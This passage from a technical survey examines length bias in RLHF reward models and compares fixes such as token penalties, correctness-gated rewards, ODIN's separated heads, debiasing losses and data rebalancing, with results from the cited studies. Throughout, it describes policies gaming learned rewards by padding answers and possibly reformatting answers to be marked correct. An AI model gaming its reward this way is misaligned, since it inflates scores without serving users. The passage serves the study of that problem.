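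"Failed" means that reward did not rise during training. The explicit penalty converged only on RLCD, and versions that applied it only past a threshold had similar trouble converging. This fits the earlier finding that most of the available reward came from length. Once the penalty cancels that reward, the policy may have little left to learn from. Even in the runs that converged, answers stayed longer than the starting policy's, and the share of the reward gain that came from length was about as high as before.

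### The frontier of score against length

The simulated annotators may themselves favor longer answers, so a drop from 50% to 44% could mean that the penalty removed useful content, or only that it made the answers shorter.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran each method many times with different settings and plotted each run's score against its average length. A run is on the frontier (also called the Pareto front) if no other run scores higher with answers that are as short or shorter. For example, a run scoring 60 at 220 tokens keeps a run scoring 58 at 250 off the frontier, but not one scoring 64 at 300. One method is better than another if its frontier is higher at the same length. Comparing single runs would not show which method is better, because almost any change in settings affects both length and score.

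They trained Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers to 300 prompts with Vicuna's own. They calculated

$$\text{win score} = 50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{prompts}},$$

so a policy level with the starting model scores 50. A tuned constant price per token raised the frontier under both PPO and ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. It raised it less than *ODIN*'s own method, a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality. The penalty's extra setting gave it more runs in this comparison, and thus more chances of a good one, so its second place is probably not bad luck. Strengthening the KL penalty without other changes shortened answers but also lowered the win score, as on WebGPT.

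A policy trained with the length penalty can still pad its answers. When asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, one such policy correctly answered that the sum is 8. Its answer then repeated the point, added a line about being glad to have helped and offered further assistance, for a total of 69 tokens. A policy trained with the separated reward made the correction in 18 tokens.

A frontier removes the judge's preference for length only on average. It can't remove the judge's other biases, so a policy can reach the frontier with answers that are wrong but persuasive.

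### Penalties that depend on correctness

In mathematics and coding, a program can check the answer, so the reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting a constant penalty per token is still risky because of problems the model cannot yet solve. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and the model learns to write shorter wrong answers.

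A common training algorithm makes this worse. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R'_i - \text{mean}(R')}{\text{std}(R')},$$

then makes answers with positive advantages more likely. When all the attempts are wrong, $R'_i = -\alpha L_i$, and the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{-\alpha L_i + \alpha\,\text{mean}(L)}{\alpha\,\text{std}(L)} = \frac{\text{mean}(L) - L_i}{\text{std}(L)}.$$

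The price has canceled out. Even a tiny penalty pushes the policy toward shorter answers at full strength on these problems.

The usual remedy charges for length only once the answer is right. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the basic form:

$$R' = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma L & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Short wrong answers now earn no more than long ones, and every correct answer earns more than every wrong one as long as $\gamma L$ stays below 1. But the paper warns that simply combining length penalties with correctness rewards often hurts performance. One reason is that training can still discourage a correct answer. With $\gamma = 0.0001$, suppose three correct attempts take 2,000, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens and a fourth is wrong. Their rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, with a mean of 0.45, so the 8,000-token solution has a negative advantage.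 This is harmless if the extra tokens were wasted, but harmful if they were spent on careful checking that harder problems need.

*DLER* (Liu, Dong et al., 2025) used an even simpler rule, which gives no reward to any response over 4,000 tokens. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on competition mathematics. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy kept falling. Early in training, all 16 attempts at nearly half of the problems earned zero, mostly because they ran over the limit. The researchers fixed this by changing the optimization. They normalized advantages over the whole batch, skipped problems where all attempts earned the same reward, and loosened a limit on the size of updates. That limit had suppressed words such as "wait" and "alternatively," which often begin a new line of reasoning.

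Li and colleagues instead multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$R' = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha L/\bar{L}},$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average length of the attempts at that problem. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.33$, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75 and one twice as long earns 0.60. A wrong answer earns zero at any length. Both teams started from the same model, and Li and colleagues also retested the model that Liu and colleagues had released. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, and on the easier MATH problems.

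| Tested by | Model | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Original | 55.4%, 13,241 | 93.6%, 3,999 |
| Liu and colleagues | 4,000-token limit | 55.6%, 3,230 | 94.2%, 1,634 |
| Li and colleagues | Original | 52.4%, 13,213 | 92.1%, 3,994 |
| Li and colleagues | 4,000-token limit | 49.5%, 3,272 | 93.2%, 1,650 |
| Li and colleagues | GRPO without a penalty | 57.1%, 11,079 | 92.1%, 5,006 |
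| Li and colleagues | Multiplied reward | 60.1%, 7,923 | 94.0%, 1,764 |

On MATH, both methods cut length by more than half without losing accuracy. On AIME, Liu and colleagues found that the 4,000-token limit did not reduce accuracy, while Li and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy by about three points. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so small differences mean little. But AIME accuracy also fell, from 66.4% to 63.5%, when Liu and colleagues applied a looser limit of 6,000 tokens to a stronger Nemotron model. They attributed the drop to the public training data, and recovered the lost accuracy by merging the trained model with the original, which made responses somewhat longer.

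The teams also disagree about what matters most. Liu and colleagues found that, after their changes to the optimization, switching penalties only traded accuracy against length without improving the trade-off. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty to the reward lowered task performance at every weight they tried, while multiplying the reward by a penalty did not. These findings may be compatible. Li and colleagues used GRPO's normalization within each group, which can cancel out the weight of an added penalty, and Liu and colleagues had replaced that step.

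A length penalty that depends on correctness can still reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues also tested an earlier method that penalizes correct answers based on how their length compares with the group's. On AIME 2024, it matched the accuracy of GRPO without a penalty, at about 41%. On MATH, however, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 60.5% at the stronger of two settings. They attribute this drop to a bias toward shallow reasoning on easier problems.

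The protection may also fail to carry over to other tasks. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a 2026 write-up of experiments on Qwen3-4B, used the reward

$$R' = \text{accuracy} \times \big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big),$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which an answer's length exceeds the average for correct attempts. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct answer always earns at least 0.6. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up. But when the model had to count the spelling errors in a 2,500-token text containing one mistake, its accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. The original model had recited and checked every word. In half of its wrong answers, the penalized model had only considered the text paragraph by paragraph. With about 100 trials for each model, the drop is suggestive rather than certain.

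### Hidden reasoning and the final answer

Most of the tokens in these mathematics experiments are reasoning that the model writes before its final answer, and products often hide or summarize that reasoning. The Qwen3-4B experiment, for instance, counted both the reasoning and the final answer. A fall from 13,000 tokens to 3,000 mainly saves computation and waiting time, and the final answer may stay the same length.

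The causes of growth in length also differ. A program that checks a mathematical result gives no extra credit for length, and Li and colleagues attribute the growth there to models reasoning at great length for a slightly better chance of being right. Some of that reasoning catches errors. These experiments show that models can often reason more briefly with little loss of accuracy, but they are not evidence that a penalty removes length bias from the answers people read.

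### What a learned reward lacks

Padding can't turn a wrong result into a right one, so when the reward is a correctness check, the length penalty only has to remove waste. With a learned reward, the penalty also has to offset any bias toward length. A correctness check also makes it clear when an answer is good enough to start shortening. A Bradley-Terry reward has no such threshold, because a score of 1 might belong to an excellent answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another.

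Multiplying a raw learned reward by a length factor can even backfire. If an answer scores −2, the factors above give −1.5 at average length and −1.2 at twice that length, so the longer of two equally bad answers wins. Li and colleagues avoided this in their chat experiments by comparing each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt:

$$R = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

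The result lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the chance that the answer beats the reference. The penalty for extra length is then larger for good answers than for bad ones. But $r$ may still include a length bonus, and the formula can't separate that bonus from quality.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode turned off, so the measured length included only the answer. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, which had given lower scores to verbose solutions in the GSM8K test. Even so, GRPO without a length penalty doubled the average answer length on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the multiplied reward, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8, compared with 90.6 without the penalty and 77.2 before training.

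Achieving those scores at half the length is a clear improvement in the tradeoff between score and length. But the scores come from an AI judge, so they don't show that the shorter answers were as accurate. Lamparth and colleagues found that a constant penalty per token with the same reward model made a smaller policy less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

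## Reward models that score length separately from quality

Several research groups have changed how the reward model is trained, rather than penalizing length during reinforcement learning. They train it with a second part that accounts for length, then discard that part and use the rest as the reward. The difficulty is making sure that this removes the length bias but keeps the quality signal.

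### A small model that absorbs the bias

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues train two reward models side by side on the same preference pairs. The main expert has about 7 billion parameters. The bias-only expert has 560 million and uses a higher learning rate, and random noise is added to the numerical representation of each token in its input. Small models with high learning rates tend to pick up simple patterns, and the noise blurs the meaning of an answer without changing its length.

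The team combines the two as a product of experts, which multiplies their outputs and normalizes the result. Suppose the main expert scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one by $d_m$, and the bias-only expert scores it higher by $d_b$. If we turn each difference into a Bradley-Terry probability, the normalized product is

$$\frac{\sigma(d_m)\,\sigma(d_b)}{\sigma(d_m)\,\sigma(d_b) + \big(1-\sigma(d_m)\big)\big(1-\sigma(d_b)\big)} = \sigma(d_m + d_b).$$

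So multiplying the probabilities is the same as adding the score differences, and the two experts share the work of explaining each label.

Suppose the bias-only expert scores the longer answer 2 points higher, and the main expert still scores both answers equally. If the longer answer was chosen, the combined model already gives that choice a probability of 88%, so the gradient on the main expert's score difference has a magnitude of 0.12, compared with 0.50 if the main expert were training alone. If the shorter answer was chosen, the magnitude is 0.88. The main expert therefore learns most from pairs where length predicts the wrong choice. After training, the bias-only expert is discarded and the main expert provides the reward for PPO.

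This loss has no term for length, so the bias-only expert can absorb any pattern simple enough for it to learn, including useful ones. The method therefore depends heavily on that expert being weak. Shen and colleagues compared experts of four sizes, and at every size the bias-only expert's accuracy was within a percentage point of the main expert's. The bias-only expert reached 56.4% at 560 million parameters and 66.7% at 7.1 billion. The chosen answer is longer in 58% of pairs in a test set drawn from the same source, according to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. The small expert could therefore have reached its accuracy from length alone, but the large one must have learned something else as well.

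The method reduced length bias but did not remove it. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the Pearson correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for one base model, from 0.28 to 0.22 for another and from 0.18 to 0.15 for a third. The effect on policies was larger. PPO with a standard reward model raised the average length of one policy's answers from 513 to 689 (apparently in characters, since the limit was 512 tokens), while PPO with the main expert raised it to 586. Human annotators gave the policy trained with the main expert a 57% win rate against the one trained with the standard reward model, counting ties as half. Shen and colleagues caution that this evaluation used a limited number of samples.

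### Two outputs on one model

*ODIN* replaces the second model with a second output. The small layer that produces a reward model's score, called a head, multiplies the model's internal representation of an answer by a vector of weights. Chen, Zhu and colleagues use two heads on the same representation, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$). The ranking loss applies to their sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_c) + r^L(x,y_c) - r^Q(x,y_r) - r^L(x,y_r)\big).$$

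This loss can't assign the heads different jobs, because a total score of 2.1 could be 1.5 plus 0.6 or 0 plus 2.1. A second loss does that, using the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between each head's scores and the number of tokens $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L}_L = \big|\rho(r^Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r^L, \ell).$$

It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. The correlations come from small training batches, so they are noisy and may not hold for new answers. A third loss therefore pushes the heads' weight vectors toward being orthogonal, so that they read different directions in the representation:

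$$\mathcal{L}_O = \big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|.$$

The quality head could minimize its part of the last two losses by shrinking its weights to zero, because a score of zero for every answer has no correlation with length and a zero vector is orthogonal to every other vector. The length head would then do all the ranking, and removing it would leave nothing useful. The method prevents this with weight normalization, which controls the size of each weight vector separately from its direction.

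Training minimizes the sum of the three losses, with the correlation loss applied once to the chosen answers and once to the rejected ones. The length head is then discarded, and reinforcement learning uses only $r^Q$.

This reward model was built from Vicuna-7B and trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree, from −1 to 1. On the test set, where the chosen answer was longer in 66% of pairs, tau between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Most of the change came from the correlation loss. Without the orthogonality loss, tau was already −0.04 and accuracy was still 70.1%, although adding that loss produced better policies.

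### What a correlation near zero leaves in place

From these figures, the reward model appears to have lost its dependence on length with almost no loss of accuracy, but the results look different when accuracy is split by which answer was longer.

| | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 86.8% | 39.3% | 47.5 |
| *ODIN* without the orthogonality loss | 83.3% | 44.8% | 38.5 |
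| *ODIN* | 82.4% | 45.4% | 37.0 |

When the shorter answer was better, the corrected model still chose the longer one more than half the time. The correction nearly eliminated the correlation with length but closed only about a fifth of the gap.

These accuracies imply that the standard model picked the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%, compared with 66% for the human labels. A score unrelated to length would pick the longer answer about half the time. Some preference for longer answers may be deserved, and noisy labels could explain part of the low accuracy on the second group, but ODIN is clearly not neutral between long and short answers.

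The correlation loss doesn't measure this kind of neutrality, because it compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers in the batch, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones. These are almost always answers to different prompts. The loss therefore reduces the pooled correlation, but the policy responds to differences between answers to the same prompt.

Two other groups have retrained ODIN on different data. Bu, Huo and colleagues used WebGPT for *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), and Zhao, Cai and colleagues used part of the Anthropic data for *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. Each table cell gives a standard reward model's accuracy, then ODIN's.

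| Data and base model | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | 80.6%, 54.9% | 35.8%, 61.0% | 62.2%, 57.9% |
| Anthropic, Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7%, 78.6% | 56.9%, 59.5% | 70.1%, 70.1% |
| Anthropic, Gemma 2 9B | 80.9%, 76.8% | 47.6%, 56.7% | 66.4%, 67.8% |

On the Anthropic data, the corrected model was still about 20 points more accurate when the longer answer was right. On WebGPT, it became more accurate when the shorter answer was right, and its overall accuracy dropped by more than four points. The groups may have weighted the losses differently, but the method doesn't remove a predictable amount of length bias.

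The policies trained with ODIN are more direct evidence of its value. They had a better frontier of score against length at average lengths of 210 tokens or more. Chen and colleagues also had eight college students compare answers from the ODIN policies with answers of roughly equal average length from policies trained with the standard reward model. Each comparison covered 60 prompts, with at least three ratings per prompt. The students preferred the ODIN policies at every length, and by a wider margin when the answers were longer.

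Matching the lengths makes this a fairer test than most, but the study was small. The raters' guidelines listed fit with the user's intent, clarity, directness and brevity as criteria, but not correctness. On benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the policies scored about the same as the starting model, except for a rise from 32.7% to 34.6% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Policies trained with the standard reward model reached 33.9%. Neither the ratings nor the benchmarks measure whether the policies' longer, open-ended answers were accurate. Such gaps are common. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to certify success.

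### Adding length back where the prompt calls for it

Bu and colleagues argue that removing length from the reward altogether is a mistake because how long an answer people want depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old probably wants some detail, but a sentence may be enough for someone who asks what makes garlic spicy.

Their reward model keeps ODIN's two heads, with the same correlation and orthogonality losses, and requires each head to rank the pairs on its own as well. A third head reads only the prompt and produces a weight $w(x)$, which determines how much of the length score to add back:

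$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r^L(x,y).$$

The main ranking loss applies to this total, so the weight is learned from the same preference pairs. The total also serves as the reward during reinforcement learning. In effect, each prompt gets its own weight on length. A full answer about changing a tire and a plain answer about loosening a wheel nut could then both win, which wasn't possible with a single weight for all prompts. But if the weight for a prompt is positive, the policy can still increase its reward on that prompt by padding.

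The evidence that uniform removal fails comes mainly from the WebGPT results above. ODIN's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 54.9% on the pairs Bu and colleagues call length-sensitive, where the longer answer was chosen. Their model reached 69.5% on those pairs, 53.5% on the others and 63.2% overall, slightly better than the standard reward model's 62.2%.

However, they sorted these pairs by the label, not by what the question asked for. A pair counts as length-sensitive whenever the longer answer won, even if the rater preferred it only for its length. Any correction that makes a model pick longer answers less often will tend to lose accuracy on those pairs and gain it on the rest. The drop in overall accuracy shows that length helped predict WebGPT's labels, but it would also do so if the raters were biased.

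A second test avoids this dependence on the label. The researchers took preference data from Reddit forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and measured how closely human ratings followed length in each. They then altered the lengths of the answers and recorded how much each reward model's accuracy changed. The standard model depended heavily on length in every forum, and ODIN depended on it less. The adaptive model's dependence varied by forum and followed the human pattern more closely. This suggests that the prompt head learned real differences between subjects. However, the human ratings may themselves contain length bias, and the test covered only four forums.

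Bu and colleagues also trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4o compare them with a policy trained on the standard reward model. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses; the rest were ties.

| Policy | Average tokens | All prompts | Chosen answer was longer | Chosen answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ODIN* | 206 | 28 to 31 | 26 to 40 | 30 to 22 |
| Adaptive | 228 | 37 to 28 | 40 to 30 | 34 to 26 |

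The standard policy's answers averaged 261 tokens and the starting policy's averaged 198. A judge's preference for length can't explain why the adaptive policy beat the standard one, because the adaptive policy's answers were shorter. It could explain part of the adaptive policy's advantage over ODIN, whose answers were even shorter.

The reward model's gain in accuracy at predicting the labels was less consistent. On the Anthropic data, the adaptive model was again more accurate than the standard one, with 65.1% against 63.4%. It was less accurate than the standard model on Stack and with both of the other base models tested, but more accurate than ODIN in all five settings.

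### Dependence that is not a straight line

ODIN and the adaptive model both rely on the Pearson correlation, which detects only linear trends. Suppose a reward rises with length up to 150 tokens and falls at the same rate beyond that. If answer lengths are spread evenly around 150 tokens, the reward's correlation with length is zero, yet it still pushes every answer toward 150 tokens.

In the reward models that Zhao and colleagues trained, reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then leveled off and sometimes declined slightly. To remove this dependence, they first train an ordinary reward model, then a small network that predicts an answer's reward from its length alone. They then alternate between updating the small network for eight steps and the reward model for eight steps. During its steps, the reward model learns to rank the preference pairs while reducing the correlation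 between its scores and the network's predictions. Because the network can learn a curve, removing this correlation can remove a curved dependence on length.

This left a much smaller accuracy gap than ODIN did between pairs where the chosen answer was longer and pairs where it was shorter. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 73.6% on the first group and 65.7% on the second. Overall accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 70.1% for ODIN. The researchers also used each reward model to label preference pairs for DPO. The policy trained on ODIN's labels averaged 244 tokens per answer and beat the starting model in 63% of GPT-4's comparisons, while the policy trained on the new model's labels averaged 174 tokens and won 67%. When ODIN was used to choose the best of eight answers, it mostly shifted its choices from long answers toward medium-length ones, as might happen if it had removed a linear relationship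 between reward and length but left a nonlinear one.

A more general approach uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only if the two are independent. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to maximize the mutual information between its preferences and the content of the answers, and to minimize the mutual information between its preferences and a bias label $b$. For length, $b$ records only whether the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one.

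Mutual information is hard to calculate directly, so they use bounds. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss handles the information about content. For length, a small classifier $q$ tries to guess $b$ from $\Delta h$, the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers. The reward model learns to reduce

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\left[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\right],$$

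where $B$ is the number of pairs in the batch. The first term measures how well the classifier's guess for a pair fits that pair's own label, and the second how well the same guess fits the labels of the whole batch. If the representation contains nothing about which answer is longer, the two are equal on average. The classifier and the reward model train in alternation, so the classifier keeps looking for traces of length that remain.

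Unlike ODIN's correlation loss, this method compares the two answers in each pair. But the label is the same whether one answer is longer by 5 tokens or by 500, so the method can miss a dependence on how much longer an answer is.

The measured reduction was modest. On RM-Bench, the Pearson correlation between reward and length fell from 0.53 to 0.47. A coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and raising it shows the cost:

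| Strength | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 88.9% | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 74.9% | 71.3% | 64.4% |

The stronger correction cut the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard from 41 points to 10. Accuracy on Normal, where both answers have the same style, fell by 2.3 points. That drop is a sign of overcorrection, because removing only the style bias should not lower accuracy on those comparisons. Accuracy on RewardBench, another test of reward models, also fell significantly. Li and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ for their main experiments, which preserves more of the quality signal but leaves most of the gap.

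They then used the corrected reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, compared with 63.3% for a public Skywork reward model and 61.4% for a linear length penalty. Answers to difficult chat prompts averaged 679 tokens, down from 754 for the baseline. But about three-quarters of the accuracy gain came from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, where the score rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Training on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so it may have started giving its answers in a form that is marked correct. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was 0.9 points, and reading comprehension fell by 4.5. Training the reward model took 67 minutes on eight GPUs, instead of the usual 50.

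The same method can target several biases at once, with a classifier for each. In an experiment with flattering phrases planted in the training data, correcting for both length and flattery raised accuracy on RM-Bench more than correcting for length alone. But each correction was a little weaker than when used alone. The correlation with length was 0.44 instead of 0.42, and accuracy on a test of flattery was 85.6% instead of 88.0%.

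Few of these studies measure how the separation affects a reward's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) does so for a reward based on the scores of a critic, a model trained to estimate how well an answer will do. The critic's scores fell as answers got longer, partly for a legitimate reason and partly because of bias, and the two trends overlapped. Correcting for length reduced how often a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one from 95.9% to 94.1%. The correlation between score and length went from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct answers and from −0.32 to +0.22 among wrong ones, so the corrected reward favored shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. When the researchers trained policies with corrections of different strengths, no setting of this continuous reward produced a substantial, lasting gain. Answers got shorter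 at one extreme and longer at the other, and performance declined in both cases.

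## Changing the comparisons a reward model learns from

Some researchers keep an ordinary reward model and change the preference pairs, which extra heads and bias-only experts leave as they are. In the original pairs, the longer answer wins more often than the shorter one. Researchers drop some pairs, add new ones, or have a language model rewrite the answers so that length and content no longer vary together.

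### Length balancing

The simplest change is to drop pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if there were more pairs in which the chosen answer was 20 tokens longer than pairs in which it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs from the larger group until the two groups were the same size. In the remaining data, knowing which answer is longer does not help predict which one was chosen.

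They also tried two other changes to the data. One kept only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had shown low confidence, about half of the total. The other added pairs whose two answers came from different prompts. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out labels and its within-prompt correlation with length.

| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
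| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the positive correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy fell by eight or nine points, leaving the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance. That model had probably learned little from its labels apart from length. Lost data probably isn't the main reason for the fall, since the longer answer had won only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs and balancing them should not require discarding many.

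On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Balancing removes the link between length and label in the training pairs, but the correlation is measured on new answers the policy writes. If the winning RLCD answers contain more detail than losing answers of the same length, the model can learn to reward detail, and longer new answers will usually have more of it. Some of the remaining correlation of 0.62 would then be legitimate. Singhal and colleagues suggest only that the bias may be harder to eliminate on RLCD.

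Dropping the easy examples and keeping the low-confidence pairs tested whether a few easy examples cause the bias. This lowered accuracy on all three datasets and left the WebGPT correlation almost unchanged, so easy examples can't be the whole explanation.

The policies trained against these reward models performed differently from what the accuracies suggest. This table shows each policy's average response length in tokens and how often the simulated annotators preferred it to the policy from standard training.

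| Reward model's training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Balanced by length | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |
| Random pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers about 40% shorter than the policy from standard training, and shorter than the starting policy's 203 tokens. The annotators still preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time, so a preference for length can't explain the result. The balanced reward model trained a better policy even though its accuracy was eight points lower.

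### Why accuracy on the original labels misleads

The held-out pairs have the same skew toward longer answers as the training pairs, so reproducing that skew raises a reward model's measured accuracy. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the test pairs. A biased model is right on 80% of those pairs and 50% of the pairs where the shorter answer wins, so its overall accuracy is 68%. A corrected model that is right on 66% of both groups scores two points lower. On a test set with equal numbers of longer and shorter winners, the biased model would score 65% and the corrected one 66%.

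Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that reward models can predict which answer was chosen about as accurately when they are given the wrong prompt. They trained six reward models on OpenAssistant comparisons and tested them on held-out pairs, where the chosen answer was longer 59.8% of the time. The models were right on 56% to 64% of pairs. They then replaced every prompt with one from a different pair, so that neither answer was related to the question. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 64%, and each model picked the same answer as before in at least 85% of pairs. One model was right 96% of the time when the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one, and 9% of the time when it was much shorter.

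A drop in accuracy after balancing can therefore be harmless, but it can also reflect a real loss, because balancing treats the whole skew as bias. Suppose the longer answer wins 70 of 100 pairs in which the answers differ by 50 tokens. It wins 60 of those because it is more complete, and the other 10 because raters are biased toward length. Balancing drops 40 of the 70 at random, which leaves 30 wins on each side. The reward model then learns from data in which 50 extra tokens don't predict quality, although they should predict it weakly. Subtracting a fitted line from the reward has the same fault. If balancing had gone too far, we would expect negative correlations like those on WebGPT and Stack, though these are small.

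### Pairing answers across prompts

Random pairing keeps all the original comparisons and adds new ones. Each new comparison pairs an answer that lost its own comparison with a winning answer to a different prompt. For example, the 60-word answer about stale bread might be paired with a full set of instructions for changing a tire, with the question about bread as the prompt. The bread answer is labeled "chosen" because it at least addresses the question. Singhal and colleagues added enough of these pairs to enlarge the dataset by 25%.

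The method wasn't designed to target length, but it might still reduce length bias. The added pairs take their winners from answers that lost before and their losers from answers that won. Since the original winners were longer on average, the shorter answer should win more often in the added pairs than in the original ones. A model also has to use the prompt to label the added pairs correctly.

Random pairing halved the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT and raised the reward model's accuracy by a point. The WebGPT policy's answers shrank from 230 tokens to 139, and annotators liked them about as much. The other two policies' answers did not get shorter. On RLCD, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43, but answers grew from 94 tokens to 112 and lost more often. A weaker correlation on sampled answers therefore did not reliably lead to shorter answers after training.

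The added pairs are also very easy. During training, the model was most confident on these pairs. They teach a reward model to notice that an answer is off topic, which is much simpler than noticing a mistake in a relevant answer.

### Rewriting answers to separate length from content

A more direct approach is to create the pairs of answers that ordinary data lacks, with the same content but different lengths, or different content but the same length. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write these pairs. They call them counterfactual pairs because each rewrite shows how an answer would look if only its length or only its content had changed.

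They started with 50,000 pairs from a large public collection, all with the longer answer preferred. Let A be the long answer and B the short one. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers in several ways to change the length but not the meaning, such as cutting filler, merging sentences or removing repetition. One rewrite, A′, keeps A's content but falls in the same length range as B (there are five ranges, from under 41 tokens to over 377). A reference reward model then compared the rewrites. If it had preferred A to B but now preferred B to A′, the researchers took length to be the reason for its first choice. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of its rewrites reversed the preference, and 47% of pairs met this test. The new training pair consists of A′ and B, with B labeled as better.

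GPT-4o-mini also wrote versions of A that were similar in length but different in content. In the paper's example, an answer about a singer's career is changed so that the "fourth studio album" becomes the fifth and the 1970s become the 1980s. The original is labeled as the better answer. Together the two procedures produced about 412,000 training pairs.

Several things can go wrong here:

- **Shortening can remove content.** The method allows a rewrite from the 204–377 token range down to under 41 tokens, and few answers survive that intact. If A′ loses to B because it left something out, the new label tells the reward model that A's content was worse.
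- **A change in content is not always for the worse.** One of the rewriting instructions asks for elaboration. In the singer example, this version adds the names of hit songs, yet the training label still marks it as inferior. A substituted fact could even correct an error in the original.
- **The quality check is weak.** A classifier was supposed to reject rewrites that had changed the wrong property. But its own training labels came from the instruction behind each rewrite, which assumes that the instruction worked. It rejected fewer than 1% of the rewrites.
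- **The labels depend on another reward model.** Whether B really beats A′ is the reference model's judgment, and the reference model is the one whose judgment is in doubt.

The results show a large drop in length bias but no clear ability to recognize quality. Kim and colleagues selected comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, in which the voters preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model agreed with the voters 24.9% of the time, the retrained one 49.3%, and the researchers' version of ODIN 46.3%. Random guessing would score 50% on this test, and so would a model that ignored length but could not recognize quality.

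RewardBench tests whether the model can still distinguish good answers from bad ones. After retraining, its average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, accuracy on safety rose from 33.4% to 52.9%, and all four categories ended within three points of chance. On RewardBench 2, where guessing among four options gives 25%, the retrained model scored about 28%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the method preserves general performance, but the original model had little general performance to preserve, and a model that scored answers almost at random would get similar results.

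The policies did better than this suggests. A policy trained with the original reward model won 28% of comparisons against answers from LLaMA-2-7B-chat. Two policies trained with counterfactual reward models won 31% and 33%, with answers about half as long. They also had higher win rates than the first policy against newer Llama models, though every policy lost most of those comparisons. The experiments don't explain how a reward model that scores near chance could produce these gains. The ODIN policy won only 11%, but it was trained with different software and settings, so the comparison may be unfair.

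### Asking for a length in the prompt

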